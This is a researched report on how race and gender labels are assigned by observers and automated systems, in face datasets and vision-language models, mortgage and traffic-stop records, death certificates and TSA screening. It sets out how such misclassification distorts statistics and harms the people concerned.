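No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Instagram test, so published results don't show whether today's commercial services label trans people more accurately. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), the closest recent test of such services, found that Amazon's and Clarifai's services each labelled 85% of photographs of men with Down syndrome correctly. In the comparison group, Amazon's was right for 94% of men and Clarifai's for 97%. Amazon's service made no errors on women with Down syndrome.

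The main technical change is that general models can now classify a face when simply asked to. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes these models' agreement with human observers on perceived gender as nearly perfect when the only choices are male and female.

Xiang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how well guesses from faces match self-identification. Their dataset, FHIBE, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and reported their own pronouns. They tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and found that it often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". It also scored a gender-neutral description above a gendered one for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she",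 as if men were the default. Another model, BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so newer models may behave differently. Xiang and colleagues collected pronouns instead of gender identity because they considered gender identity more sensitive, so their figures do not include an error rate for trans people.

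A model that answers in words can give answers other than male or female, but researchers often restrict it to those two. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) determines a model's gender prediction in one test by comparing the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word, which ignores every other pronoun. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) asked four models to guess whether a faceless figure was "male or female". A human checker had removed every picture with visible signs of gender, so the remaining pictures gave no grounds for either answer.

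Offering more gender options makes little difference if the model rarely uses them. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave a model "nonbinary" as an option for labelling 5,675,715 people in AI-generated pictures. The model used it 332 times, or about once in 17,000. This rate can't be compared with a true one because the people in the pictures do not exist. Labelling real people would still be difficult because being non-binary is not a matter of appearance.

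### How face datasets get their race labels

Researchers need photographs with race labels to train or test a program that guesses race, and strangers usually assign those labels. FairFace, a widely used set of about 100,000 faces from the photo site Flickr, has seven categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, assigned the labels. The creators then trained a model on the workers' answers and rechecked the faces where the model and the workers disagreed.

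Observers assigned these labels, but later users do not always treat them that way. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) wrongly describes FairFace's categories as "self-identified". The labels also serve as the answer key in tests of newer models. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tests 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, and *FaceLLM* (2025) lists FairFace and a similar dataset, UTKFace, as the sources of the questions on gender and race. A high score on those questions means that a model's answers usually match the labellers'.

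Models can now replace even the human labellers. Girrbach and colleagues wanted race labels for LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image software. They searched the captions for words linked to seven racial or ethnic categories, then asked three models to label the people in the matching pictures. They kept only the pictures on which all three agreed, trained a classifier on a sample of these, and ran it on the whole collection. This produced gender and race labels for about 200 million pictured people. The classifier was 87.4% accurate on race, but the three models had also agreed on the test pictures, so these were probably easier than average.

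Asking people how they identify is possible but expensive. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues asked participants to report their ancestry by world region and let them choose more than one. The photographs cost an average of $10.75 each to collect, on top of about $450,000 in fixed costs such as quality checks and legal services. Only a few datasets collected with consent have self-reported labels.

### Agreement between observers

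Researchers usually judge race labels by how much observers agree. A common measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 pictures by race, kappa between them was 0.654. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the two people, so the classifier agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other. They disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

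Datasets also differ in how they label race, even when their categories have the same names. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained one program on each of four datasets, using the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. The program trained on a dataset called BFW matched 90.3% of BFW's own labels but only 64.1% of FairFace's. One possible reason is that BFW shows just 800 people, too few to cover the variety in FairFace. To test this kind of explanation, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three and trained a program on each part. For three of the four datasets, the results from programs trained on parts of the same dataset matched more closely than the results from programs trained on different whole datasets, despite the much smaller number of faces used in training. This suggests that the datasets' labellers followed different rules about who belongs to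 which race.

The four programs agreed most about people labelled Black (kappa 0.78) and least about people labelled White (0.615). Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets held a narrow, stereotyped selection of Black faces, and tested the programs on photographs from eight ethnic groups:

| Ethnic group | Agreement between the four programs (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
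| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large. The programs' labels agreed for Gambians but differed for Ethiopians, although both groups are African. High agreement on "Black" may therefore mean that the datasets left out people whose race observers would have disagreed about.

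Observers can agree on labels that don't match what people call themselves. Suppose 100 people who identify as Middle Eastern send in photographs, and two observers both expect a Middle Eastern person to have dark hair and brown skin. Both label the same 40 people Middle Eastern and the other 60 White. The observers agree every time, yet 60 of the 100 labels contradict self-identification. A program trained on these labels would learn the same expectation, and a test against the same labels would count it as accurate.

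Girrbach and colleagues studied how image collections portray groups, so they needed to know only how observers perceived the people pictured. They state that they do not claim to know how those people identify. They found that men and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared unusually often alongside content about crime.

### Where face-based labels are in use

Amazon and Clarifai were still offering gender labels in early 2025, although some other vendors have withdrawn theirs. Any developer who pays for such a service can build the label into a product, so it is hard to tell from the vendors' lists of features who ends up being classified. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that automatic gender recognition is part of tools for advertising, security, health care and identity checks, but they don't describe particular installations. One known case is Giggle, an Australian app for women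 that used software to screen applicants' selfies.

In 2018, some uses that worried critics were still proposals. Keyes found papers suggesting toilets that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in, and billboards that would show cars to men and dresses to women. The actual deployments Keyes could point to were early ones, in shopping recommendations and in counting customers by gender.

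Race labels have been less common in commercial products. In 2019 Scheuerman and colleagues found that the large American companies left race out of their face analysis, while Clarifai, Kairos, Face++ and Germany-based Betaface included race or ethnicity.

The best-documented current use is research, much of it on bias in AI-generated pictures. *Beyond Content* (2025) studies how the grammar of a language affects the people that image generators draw. It had three models label each picture "male", "female" or "neither", and counted a picture as "neither" when no two models agreed. It left all the "neither" pictures out of its percentages, so the shares of men and women always add up to 100%.

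## Labels recorded by officials, and how statistics are corrected for them

The workers who labelled FairFace saw only photographs. A loan officer or police officer usually meets the person and could ask their race, but may record one without asking. A funeral director can ask only the relatives. These guesses go into official records, which governments use to look for discrimination and to calculate each group's life expectancy.

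### Mortgage lenders

US mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can check for discrimination. Applicants may refuse to answer, but if they apply in person, *Appendix B to Part 1003*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation C, requires the lender to fill in the missing answers "on the basis of visual observation or surname". A video call counts as applying in person. If someone refuses by post, by phone or on a website without video, the lender reports only that they did not provide the information.

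CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* imposes a similar duty for loans to buy or refinance a main home, and was still in force in August 2026. Under both rules, the lender must warn applicants that it may guess the information if they refuse to provide it. For 2026, CFPB exempted banks with assets of $59 million or less from Regulation C.

A lender who guesses an applicant's race or sex may choose only from broad categories. Applicants can describe themselves as Korean or name their tribe, but the lender may not do so for them. The list still has two sexes and the five races of the 1997 federal standards, which have no Middle Eastern or North African category. If Sami refused to answer at a branch, the loan officer would probably enter "White" and "male".

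A record of what the lender sees can still help reveal discrimination. The lender must report when a label was based on sight or surname, so analysts can separate guesses from applicants' own answers. However, the evidence about a lender's conduct comes from the lender itself. The same problem arises when police officers record the race of the drivers they stop.

### Police officers at traffic stops

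Texas law requires officers to record the race or ethnicity of every driver they arrest, ticket or warn, and to distinguish white from Hispanic drivers. The law, as quoted by reporters from the television station KXAN in an article for IRE, an association of investigative journalists, gives the driver's own statement priority over the officer's judgement. But the state police did not require troopers to ask drivers, so troopers could rely on their own judgement.

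In November 2015 KXAN reported that troopers had recorded large numbers of Hispanic drivers as white. Four of the five most common names among drivers recorded as white sounded Hispanic, according to Poynter (2016). The state police blamed a computer glitch, but about two weeks after the report they began requiring troopers to ask drivers their race.

*Not so black and white* (Luh 2022) studied nearly 220,000 searches by Texas troopers, most from before the change. Luh did not know how the drivers identified, so she counted them as Hispanic if more than 90% of people with their surname and more than 75% of people in their ZIP code were Hispanic, or if their home address was in a Spanish-speaking country. This is a cruder version of the reasoning behind BISG. In 26% of searches of these drivers, the trooper had recorded a different race, usually white. That figure measures disagreement with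 Luh's strict estimate, not with self-identification. Hispanic is officially an ethnicity, so some of the drivers may have considered themselves both Hispanic and white.

Luh argues that some of the misrecording was deliberate. Texas publishes figures on searches by race, and analysts often compare how frequently searches of each group find contraband such as drugs. If officers search Hispanic drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, a smaller share of the searches of Hispanic drivers will find contraband. An officer can hide this difference by recording some of the failed searches under another race.

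Suppose a trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds contraband on 30, then searches 100 white drivers and finds it on 40. The success rates of 30% and 40% suggest bias against Hispanic drivers. If the trooper records 20 of the 70 failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of white drivers, the Hispanic rate becomes 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, and the white rate becomes 40 out of 120, or 33.3%. The recorded rates now suggest bias against white drivers.

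The Texas records fit this explanation, but the effect is small. Troopers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to record a likely Hispanic driver as white when a search failed than when it succeeded. Even after successful searches, the recorded race differed from Luh's estimate for roughly a quarter of likely Hispanic drivers, so most of the disagreement must have another cause. The 2.3-point difference could also have an innocent explanation. A trooper who finds drugs will often make an arrest, and the extra time with the driver and extra paperwork give the trooper more chances to correct a mistake.

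Luh has some evidence against carelessness as the explanation. The troopers whose labels differed most between failed and successful searches had fewer mismatches overall than their colleagues. After the state police began requiring troopers to ask drivers their race, the recorded success rate for searches of Hispanic drivers fell by 10 percentage points among the most biased troopers relative to unbiased ones. Troopers searched only about 2% of the cars they stopped, so her estimates for individual troopers are very imprecise and are better evidence of a pattern across the force than grounds for accusing any one officer.

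Misrecording can also make a group almost disappear from the statistics. Criminal Legal News' *If Everybody's White, There Can't Be Any Racial Bias* reports that the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, issued more than 73,000 traffic tickets between 2015 and September 2020 and identified six of the people ticketed as Hispanic. Hispanic people made up 18% of the parish's population in 2020, so they would have received about 13,000 tickets if ticketing had matched their share of the population. Police in neighbouring New Orleans, where 8% of the population was Hispanic, issued about 7,000 tickets to Hispanic people over the same period.

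Louisiana's state police also did not count Hispanic drivers. They told ProPublica that national crime database standards do not list Hispanic as a race. Many forms don't either, but in a sample of 69 police departments, more than 80% treated Hispanic as a race when recording traffic stops. The parish had so few Hispanic drivers on file that nobody could use its records to test whether deputies treated them fairly.

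### Hospital clerks and funeral directors

A hospital clerk can usually ask the patient, but some patients arrive too ill to answer, and a busy clerk may rely on a glance and a few questions to a relative, as Sami's did. *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies*, a research review, describes two common errors in data on Indigenous people: recording another race, most often White, and recording no race at all.

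The funeral director is normally responsible for recording race on a US death certificate. The director is supposed to ask the next of kin but sometimes relies on observation (Arias, Xu and colleagues, 2021, *Mortality Profile of the Non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native Population, 2019*). *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity* reports that funeral directors and medical examiners in North Carolina may go by skin colour, hair, facial features, clothing or tattoos. Conversations with funeral directors there suggested that they enter "American Indian" only when they see an obvious sign of tribal membership. A Native person with a Spanish-sounding surname may be recorded as Hispanic and white.

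In a 1993 US survey, next of kin gave a different race from the one on the death certificate in 1.1% of all cases, and in 8.8% of cases where the certificate listed the person as American Indian, according to *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates*. The 8.8% leaves out Native people whose certificates listed them as White, and this misclassification is the larger problem.

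### How the error lowers the death rate

A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of people. For American Indian and Alaska Native (Native American) people, the two numbers come from different records. The deaths come from death certificates, on which a funeral director enters the race. The population comes from the census, in which people report their own race or someone in the household reports it for them. A woman who ticks "American Indian" on the census but is recorded as "White" on her death certificate is therefore counted in the Native American population while she is alive and among white deaths when she dies.

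In a hypothetical county, 10,000 residents identify as Native and 100,000 as white, and 1% of each group dies in a year, a true death rate of 1,000 per 100,000. If only 59 of the 100 Native people who died are recorded as Native on their death certificates, the Native death rate appears to be 590. If the other 41 are recorded as white, the white rate rises to 1,041. The Native population then appears much healthier than the white population, even though their true death rates are equal.

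The error matters less for large groups. Arias and colleagues cite earlier research in which death certificates gave almost the same number of deaths as self-identification for white people, and undercounted deaths of Black people by only 0.5%. The necessary correction for Hispanic people was about 3%.

### Following the same people until they die

Bor and colleagues (2025), in *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons*, avoided the mismatch by using the race people had reported in a survey for both numbers, whatever their death certificates said. The study covered 4,135,000 people who took part in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey in 2008. The Bureau had linked their answers to death records through 2019. About 30,500 respondents had identified only as American Indian or Alaska Native, and including those who also chose another race brought the total to 58,000.

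Of the people who had chosen only the Native category and later died, 59.0% had the same category on their death certificates, and the rest had another race. When the researchers included people who had chosen more than one race, only 39.8% of the certificates matched.

The effect on the statistics was large. This table compares the rates from the two methods, adjusted for differences in age:

| Method | Native deaths per 100,000 | US average | Native rate compared with average |
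|---|---|---|---|
| Race from death certificates | 1,067 | 1,016 | 5% higher |
| Race from the survey | 1,420 | 999 | 42% higher |

Life expectancy for people who identified only as Native was 72.7 years, 6.5 years below the US average of 79.2. The gap widened from 4.1 years in 2008–2010 to 8.0 years in 2017–2019. The 6.5-year gap is 2.9 times as large as the one in unadjusted official statistics, which must therefore have been a little over two years.

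The comparison is with *unadjusted* statistics. The government already knew about the problem, and Arias and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a corrected life expectancy of 71.8 years for 2019, seven years below their figure of 78.8 for white people. Two quite different methods thus indicate that the true gap is much larger than the one calculated from raw death certificates.

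Following a survey group has limits. The project takes each person's race from a single answer in 2008, but some people later change how they identify. The researchers left out people without a Social Security number, because they used the number to find deaths (Bird, Bor and colleagues, 2023, *Mortality Among Persons Who Self-Identify as American Indian or Alaska Native*, an earlier presentation of the project). This method also takes years to produce results, but health departments need figures every year.

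### Correction factors

A quicker method is to multiply the official death count by a factor that corrects for misclassified deaths. If death certificates identify as Native only 59 of every 100 Native people who die, the factor is 100 ÷ 59, or about 1.69.

This works only if all the errors are in one direction. Some people were recorded as "American Indian" on their certificates although they had not chosen that category alone in the survey, including some who had chosen it together with another race. Bor and colleagues calculated a factor of 1.26, which implies that for every 100 deaths among people who identified only as Native, about 79 certificates had that label. Of these, 59 belonged to people in the group and about 20 to people outside it. Multiplying 79 by 1.69 would give 134 deaths, a third too many, while multiplying it by 1.26 gives 100.

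The factor of 1.26 therefore corrects the total without measuring how many certificates are wrong. If certificates left out 41 Native people and wrongly included 41 others, the factor would be exactly 1 and the total would be correct, even though 82 certificates were wrong.

CDC calls this factor a classification ratio. To calculate it, Arias and colleagues searched death records for people who had identified as American Indian or Alaska Native in the 2010 census, alone or with another race, and found 34,366 who had died by the end of 2011. They divided the number recorded as Native in the census by the number recorded as Native on death certificates. For non-Hispanic Native people, the ratio was 1.34.

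A ratio of 1.34 means that the recorded count has to rise by 34%. Arias and colleagues equate it with 34% of the dead having the wrong race recorded. But with 134 deaths and only 100 matching certificates, the net shortfall is 34 out of 134, or 25%, which is the figure Bird and colleagues give for the same data.

#### Errors that vary with age and cause

Applying a single national ratio to all ages can correct the total number of deaths but still give the wrong numbers for each age group. The CDC ratio was 1.14 for people who died between 25 and 34, but 1.43 for those who died between 55 and 64. For every 1,000 recorded deaths in the younger group, the group's own ratio gives about 1,140, while the overall ratio gives about 1,340, or 17% too many. In the older group, the overall ratio gives about 6% too few. Deaths at young ages reduce life expectancy the most, so a single ratio would tend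 to make it look too low.

Errors also vary with the cause of death. Bor and colleagues found that certificates most often omitted Native race for deaths from heart disease and cancer, and less often for deaths from violence, drugs and alcohol. In this invented example, heart disease and overdoses each kill 100 Native people:

| Cause | True deaths | Recorded as Native | After a single correction of 1.54 |
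|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 100 | 50 | 77 |
| Overdose | 100 | 80 | 123 |
| Both | 200 | 130 | 200 |

The corrected total is right, but overdoses still appear to kill 60% more people than heart disease. A health department that used these figures to divide its budget would spend too little on heart disease. The table would also reinforce a stereotype about Native people and drugs.

Bor told Native News Online that age probably explains part of the pattern, because a younger person is more likely to leave a relative who can state their race. He also suggested that stereotypes about alcohol may make people more likely to record an alcohol-related death as Native, but he called this speculation because his team had not interviewed funeral directors. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* tested the idea with the 1993 survey by examining whether dying of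 cirrhosis, a liver disease often linked to alcohol, affected the chance of being classified as American Indian, and whether being a homicide victim affected the chance of being classified as Black. It concluded that the cause of death does influence the label.

In Washington State, errors on death certificates led to a 40% underestimate of Native death rates from opioid overdoses, according to High Country News.

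Arias and colleagues therefore calculated separate ratios by age, sex and cause. After correction, the 15 leading causes of death among Native people stayed the same, but a few changed rank. Dividing the data this way leaves few deaths in some groups. Too few infants had died to give a reliable ratio, so for infants the researchers used the mother's race as she had reported it on the birth record.

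#### When a factor goes out of date

The CDC factors are based on deaths in 2010 and 2011, and Arias and colleagues applied them to deaths in 2019. *Life Expectancy Loss among Native Americans During the COVID-19 Pandemic* applied them to 2020 and 2021, explicitly assuming that the pattern of errors had not changed. It estimated life expectancy at about 67 years for 2020 and 65 for 2021.

If funeral directors had become more accurate in the meantime, these corrections would be too large. Suppose certificates once recorded 75 of every 100 Native deaths as Native and now record 85. The old factor of 1.34 would raise the 85 to 114 instead of 100. Checking whether accuracy has changed requires comparing certificates with people's own answers again.

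### Linking deaths to patient records

Researchers can look for the people concerned in another file instead of estimating how many certificates are wrong. The Indian Health Service (IHS), the federal agency that provides health care to members of recognised tribes, keeps a register of its patients. If someone on the register is recorded as "White" on their death certificate, researchers can count the death as Native. *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies* found that linking records in this way was the most common approach in US research, used in 76 studies. US cancer registries check their cases against the IHS register every year.

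Jim, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Improving quality of mortality estimates*, matched the Indian Health Service register to the National Death Index for deaths in 2020, then checked the race on each person's death certificate. The certificates gave the wrong race for 2,998 people, 12% of those studied, according to U.S. Medicine's *Better Data Shed Light on American Indian Alaska Native Mortality Disparities*. Some of the highest error rates were in the Southern Plains and on the Pacific Coast. Correcting the labels raised the calculated death rates for Native people and widened the gap between Native and white death rates.

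The 12% and the survey study's 41% are based on different populations and different reference standards. Jim and colleagues included only non-Hispanic people in certain urban areas and in areas where the IHS arranges care. Arias and colleagues report that earlier linkage studies found far fewer errors in places with many Native residents, where a funeral director is presumably more likely to consider that the deceased may be Native. The survey study checked certificates against what people had said about themselves, while linkage studies check them against a patient register, which relies on documents.

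Many Native people are not on the IHS register. Those outside federally recognised tribes generally cannot use the IHS, and others who could may never have registered. If their certificates list them as "White", linkage will not correct the error. Stephanie Melkonian, a CDC epidemiologist who worked on the 2020 study, told U.S. Medicine that the method does not correct the race of everyone in the country, but that its estimates improve on earlier ones. Linkage also tends only to add people to the Native count, because a person's absence from the IHS register does not prove that "American Indian" on a certificate is wrong.

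Most of the corrected statistics also exclude Hispanic Native people. Arias and colleagues left them out because the census count of this group is too high, a result of how the Census Bureau assigned a race to people who had written in "some other race". Hispanic people in the United States tend to have lower death rates, so excluding Hispanic Native people may make Native mortality look somewhat worse than it is.

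| | Correction factor | Linkage to patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the "true" race | Census answers | Indian Health Service register |
| What it corrects | The number of deaths in a group | The label of each matched person in a research file |
| Whom it can miss | People whose pattern of errors differs from the average | Native people who are not on the register |
| Main risk | The factor goes out of date | The count stays too low |

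### The certificate itself

Neither correction factors nor linkage changes a death certificate. A correction factor can't show which certificates are wrong. If 100 certificates list "American Indian" and the factor is 1.34, the statistics count 134 deaths, but the 34 added deaths aren't matched to individuals, and the misclassified people's certificates still list "White". Linkage identifies individuals, but the new label goes into a CDC research database. The certificate is the source record, and only the office that keeps it can amend it. Living people may have a legal right to rectification, but here the person best able to say what the entry should be has died.

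Preventing misclassification would help both the statistics and the individual record. The National Council of Urban Indian Health's *Reports on Racial Misclassification* include recommendations for funeral directors, based on a survey and interviews about how they work. Michael Bird, a co-author of the survey study and a member of Kewa Pueblo, suggested to Native News Online that every Native person should have a tribal identity card, so that whoever handles the body can consult it. That would help enrolled members of tribes that issue cards, but not people who identify as Native without being enrolled. Bor doubts that training funeral directors would be enough for a problem of this size and favours more linkage, including with individual tribes.

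For traffic stops the remedy is simpler, because officers can ask drivers their race. Texas troopers have had to do this since November 2015. White drivers had the highest recorded search rate before the rule, but Hispanic drivers soon overtook them. The rule doesn't correct old tickets. Among those KXAN found was a speeding ticket on which the trooper had recorded a driver named Mendez as a white man.

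## What misclassification does to the people concerned

Recording the wrong race on a Texas speeding ticket may not harm the driver, because the fine is the same for white and Hispanic drivers, even if the error distorts the state's figures on searches. Other wrong labels do harm the people they describe. Those people may lose a benefit that depends on the label, be searched or attacked, be distressed when others contradict them, have to declare something false, or have to spend time and money and give up privacy to get the label changed.

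### How each harm comes about

Sami's insurer refused to pay because it had a rule about women and his file said "female". In the same way, someone can lose a job or a school place because of a wrong religion entry, and a candidate can lose a reserved university place because of a panel's view of their race. The size of the loss depends on the rule attached to the label, and some losses are trivial. Scientific American's *Can Gender Be Computed?* describes a screen in a Norwegian pizzeria that guessed customers' gender and showed women advertisements for salad and men advertisements for meat.

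Searches, suspicion and violence often result from a mismatch between two pieces of information about a person. Sami has a beard but his passport lists him as female, so a border guard may suspect that the passport is someone else's. Software could raise the same suspicion. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people about automatic gender recognition. One man said that people often accuse trans people of "catfishing", luring others into relationships with a false persona, and worried that the software would flag trans people as frauds.

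Misclassification can distress a person even if no rule depends on the label and no guard acts on it, but only if the person knows about or at least senses the label. If a program guesses Sami's gender from his name and he never finds out, it could keep a job advertisement from him without upsetting him.

When none of the answers on a form is true, a person must give a false one or give up whatever the form is for. A non-binary person faces this choice when the only options are "male" and "female". One interviewee, who is bigender, called online surveys of this kind "terrible". The false answer may also count against the person later. If Sami ticks "female" on an application to match his passport, an official who doubts him can cite that answer as his own statement.

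Correcting a label is a burden even when it succeeds. Hamidi and colleagues cite a survey of 283 trans Facebook users, who found it time-consuming and sometimes painful to edit traces of their earlier identities. Correction can also require disclosure. To get "female" changed, Sami has to tell a clerk that he is trans, which strangers do not guess from looking at him. People who fear the clerk's reaction may leave the error alone, so a register that draws few complaints may still be inaccurate.

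### The airport body scanner

Several of these harms can happen within minutes at an airport body scanner. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock (2018) describes going through one in Detroit in June 2017. Costanza-Chock is a non-binary, trans feminine researcher who was then at MIT.

Before scanning each passenger at a US airport, an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had to press a button for male or female. Officers did not ask the passenger which to press. They went by how the passenger presented, according to TSA's page of advice for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*. The scanner then measured the shape of the passenger's body, and its software compared that shape with the one expected for the chosen sex. Wherever the two differed too much, a yellow block appeared on a body outline on the screen.

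The scanner's software would flag Costanza-Chock's chest if the officer pressed "male" and the groin if the officer pressed "female". That day the block appeared over the groin. A more observant officer could not have prevented the alarm, because the scanner had no setting for a body like Costanza-Chock's.

The alarm led to a pat-down. TSA matched the officer's gender to the passenger's, so staff had to classify Costanza-Chock a second time. A male officer announced "I'll do it!" and walked over. Costanza-Chock objected, and a female officer stopped him and asked which officer Costanza-Chock preferred. "Neither" would have been the honest answer, but the procedure did not allow it. The female officer did the search, looking uncomfortable, while other passengers in the queue watched.

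Costanza-Chock did not expect to miss the flight, and writes that being white, a US citizen and employed by MIT made the worst outcomes unlikely. The same alarm could have more serious results for a passenger whose immigration status is in doubt. This is one person's experience, but ProPublica later reviewed trans travellers' complaints about searches and found that most of the incidents began with a scanner alarm. Neither source shows how often scanners flagged trans passengers compared with others.

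### What TSA has changed

In March 2022 TSA (2022) announced new scanner software that would not require a passenger's gender. The agency finished installing it at about 340 airports in June 2023 and reports that the software halved the rate of false alarms. TSA also stopped considering gender when its officers checked passengers' identity documents, which removed one way Sami's beard could cause problems on a domestic flight.

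According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, about 27% of passengers had a pat-down at roughly 20 airports where TSA checked the new software in May and June 2023, compared with about 52% in the 2022 fiscal year. These figures cover all passengers, so the overall rate could halve with no improvement for trans people. If one passenger in a hundred is trans, patting down all of them would add at most one percentage point to the total.

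TSA did not know whether it had searched some groups more than others, because it had not collected the data. TSA officials at all four airports that GAO visited, and all seven outside organisations it interviewed, thought that the agency's practices could lead to more searches of certain passengers, including people who are trans, wear religious headwear or have disabilities. Complaints were little help in measuring any difference, because the organisations said passengers often did not know how to complain, and TSA's separate data systems could not show how many complaints had merit. By October 2023 the agency had put clearer notices in airports and started recording the causes of extra screening.

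At least one trans woman found that the problem persisted. Writing in Defector, apparently after the update, she describes telling an officer in Detroit that she thought this "wasn't supposed to happen anymore". She had asked TSA for advice, and it had sent her a link to a page that still described the old male and female buttons.

The new software also left the pat-down rules in place, so officers still had to decide whether a passenger was a man or a woman. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order declaring that there are two unchangeable sexes, and TSA revised its procedures the next month. Associated Press' *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs* (2025) describes the revised rules, based on internal documents. Officers judge a passenger's sex by appearance, but if the passenger corrects them, an officer of the "declared sex" should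 do the search. If a passenger says they are neither male nor female, the officer must tell them that someone of the same sex has to do the search, and refer them to a supervisor if they still object.

Under these rules, Sami could correct an officer who took him for a woman, but Costanza-Chock would have no better answer to give than in 2017. The news agency's account does not mention any change to the scanners, so it leaves unclear whether the gender-neutral software was still in use after the order.

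### When a correct label does harm

The same order led TSA to bar its transgender officers from doing pat-downs. Danielle Mittereder, an officer at Dulles airport near Washington, is suing over the ban. If self-identification is the standard, TSA misclassifies her by treating her as male for searches, but it applies the ban to her because it correctly classifies her as transgender.

*Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint*, filed in February 2026, alleges that TSA keeps Mittereder from core parts of her job and from promotion solely because she is transgender. The Associated Press reports that her original complaint also alleges that the ban forced her to disclose her gender identity to colleagues and caused fear, anxiety and depression. TSA's internal documents state that the policy will not affect transgender officers' pay or promotions. Her lawyer replies that every route to promotion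 requires doing pat-downs and training others to do them. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, which runs TSA, defended the policy as protecting the comfort and safety of female travellers.

Some of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed were already afraid of correct labels. One technologist imagined software that could "out any trans person", and another interviewee feared that the government would use recognition technology to keep trans people out of federal jobs. TSA did not need such technology for its ban, but these fears show why greater accuracy does not always benefit the person classified. Software that never misclassified a trans man as a woman would stop misgendering him, but he would have a new reason to fear it if it could also identify him as trans.

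Corrections can expose people too. If Sami changes "Muslim" to "no religion", the accurate entry may put him at risk from relatives or officials who regard leaving the faith as an offence. If he changes his driving licence to "male" but not his passport, anyone who sees both can work out that he is trans.

### Distress at being misgendered

Earlier research, such as McLemore's *Experiences with Misgendering* (2015), dealt with misgendering by other people. Hamidi and colleagues cite studies that link such experiences to feelings of stigma, exclusion and oppression. They also cite a US survey in which 41% of trans respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 4.6% of the general population. The figure was 56% among those who were regularly misgendered at work. This difference probably overstates the effect of misgendering itself, because colleagues who regularly misgender someone may be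 hostile in other ways, and some attempts may have happened before the person took the job.

Hamidi and colleagues wanted to know whether a mistake by software would feel different from a mistake by a person. They recruited 13 interviewees, three of whom worked in technology, through Facebook groups, personal contacts and flyers in community centres. In phone interviews that usually lasted over an hour, they described possible uses of automatic gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, and asked the interviewees to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong.

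Seven interviewees thought that being misgendered by software would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be better. None expected to welcome it. Much of the disagreement reflected how far they trusted computers. One man said that a "more precise mathematical analysis" of him would make the error more hurtful, while a woman who works in technology said she would conclude that "this machine is stupid". Another interviewee expected a machine's mistake to hurt less because it would be unintentional.

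Two people said they found human mistakes easier to tolerate because, as one put it, "people you can correct". This suggests that letting people object might reduce distress as well as errors. A label on a screen that people cannot challenge may hurt more than the same label from a shop assistant who apologises.

The sample is too small for the seven-three-three split to show what trans people in general think. The interviewees were also predicting how they would feel, and they might react differently in practice. A direct test would give people the same wrong label and tell a randomly chosen half that it came from a person and the other half that it came from a program. Any difference in distress between the groups would then be due to the supposed source.

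Thekla Morgenroth, a social psychologist at Purdue University, has run experiments on misgendering and describes them in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Participants in the UK read about a man or woman who either followed gender norms or broke them. In one version a man had short hair and no make-up, and in another he had long hair, make-up and jewellery. Participants then chose a toilet, a sports team and pronouns for him. They were more likely to send the man in make-up to the women's toilet, although the text said plainly that he was a man. Participants denied trans people's gender more often overall, but breaking gender norms made denial more likely for both trans and non-trans people.

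Most participants who made these choices knew which toilet the person would want to use, so telling them the person's gender again would have changed little. The experiments do not measure how this treatment feels to the person, but if the interviewee who cared about intention is typical, a deliberate denial would hurt more than a mistake.

### The dispute over American Indians

The best-known study of distress and racial misclassification is by the sociologists Mary Campbell and Lisa Troyer, who published it in 2007. They used Add Health, a large survey that has followed Americans who were at secondary school in 1994. It recorded each person's own statement of their race and, separately, the race the interviewer thought they were. A University of Iowa release on Newswise gives the results for American Indians from a 2006 version of the study:

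| | Observer recorded another race | Observer recorded American Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Had thought about suicide | 13% | 6% |
| Had attempted suicide | 3% | 1% |
| Was seeing a counsellor or therapist | 8% | 5% |

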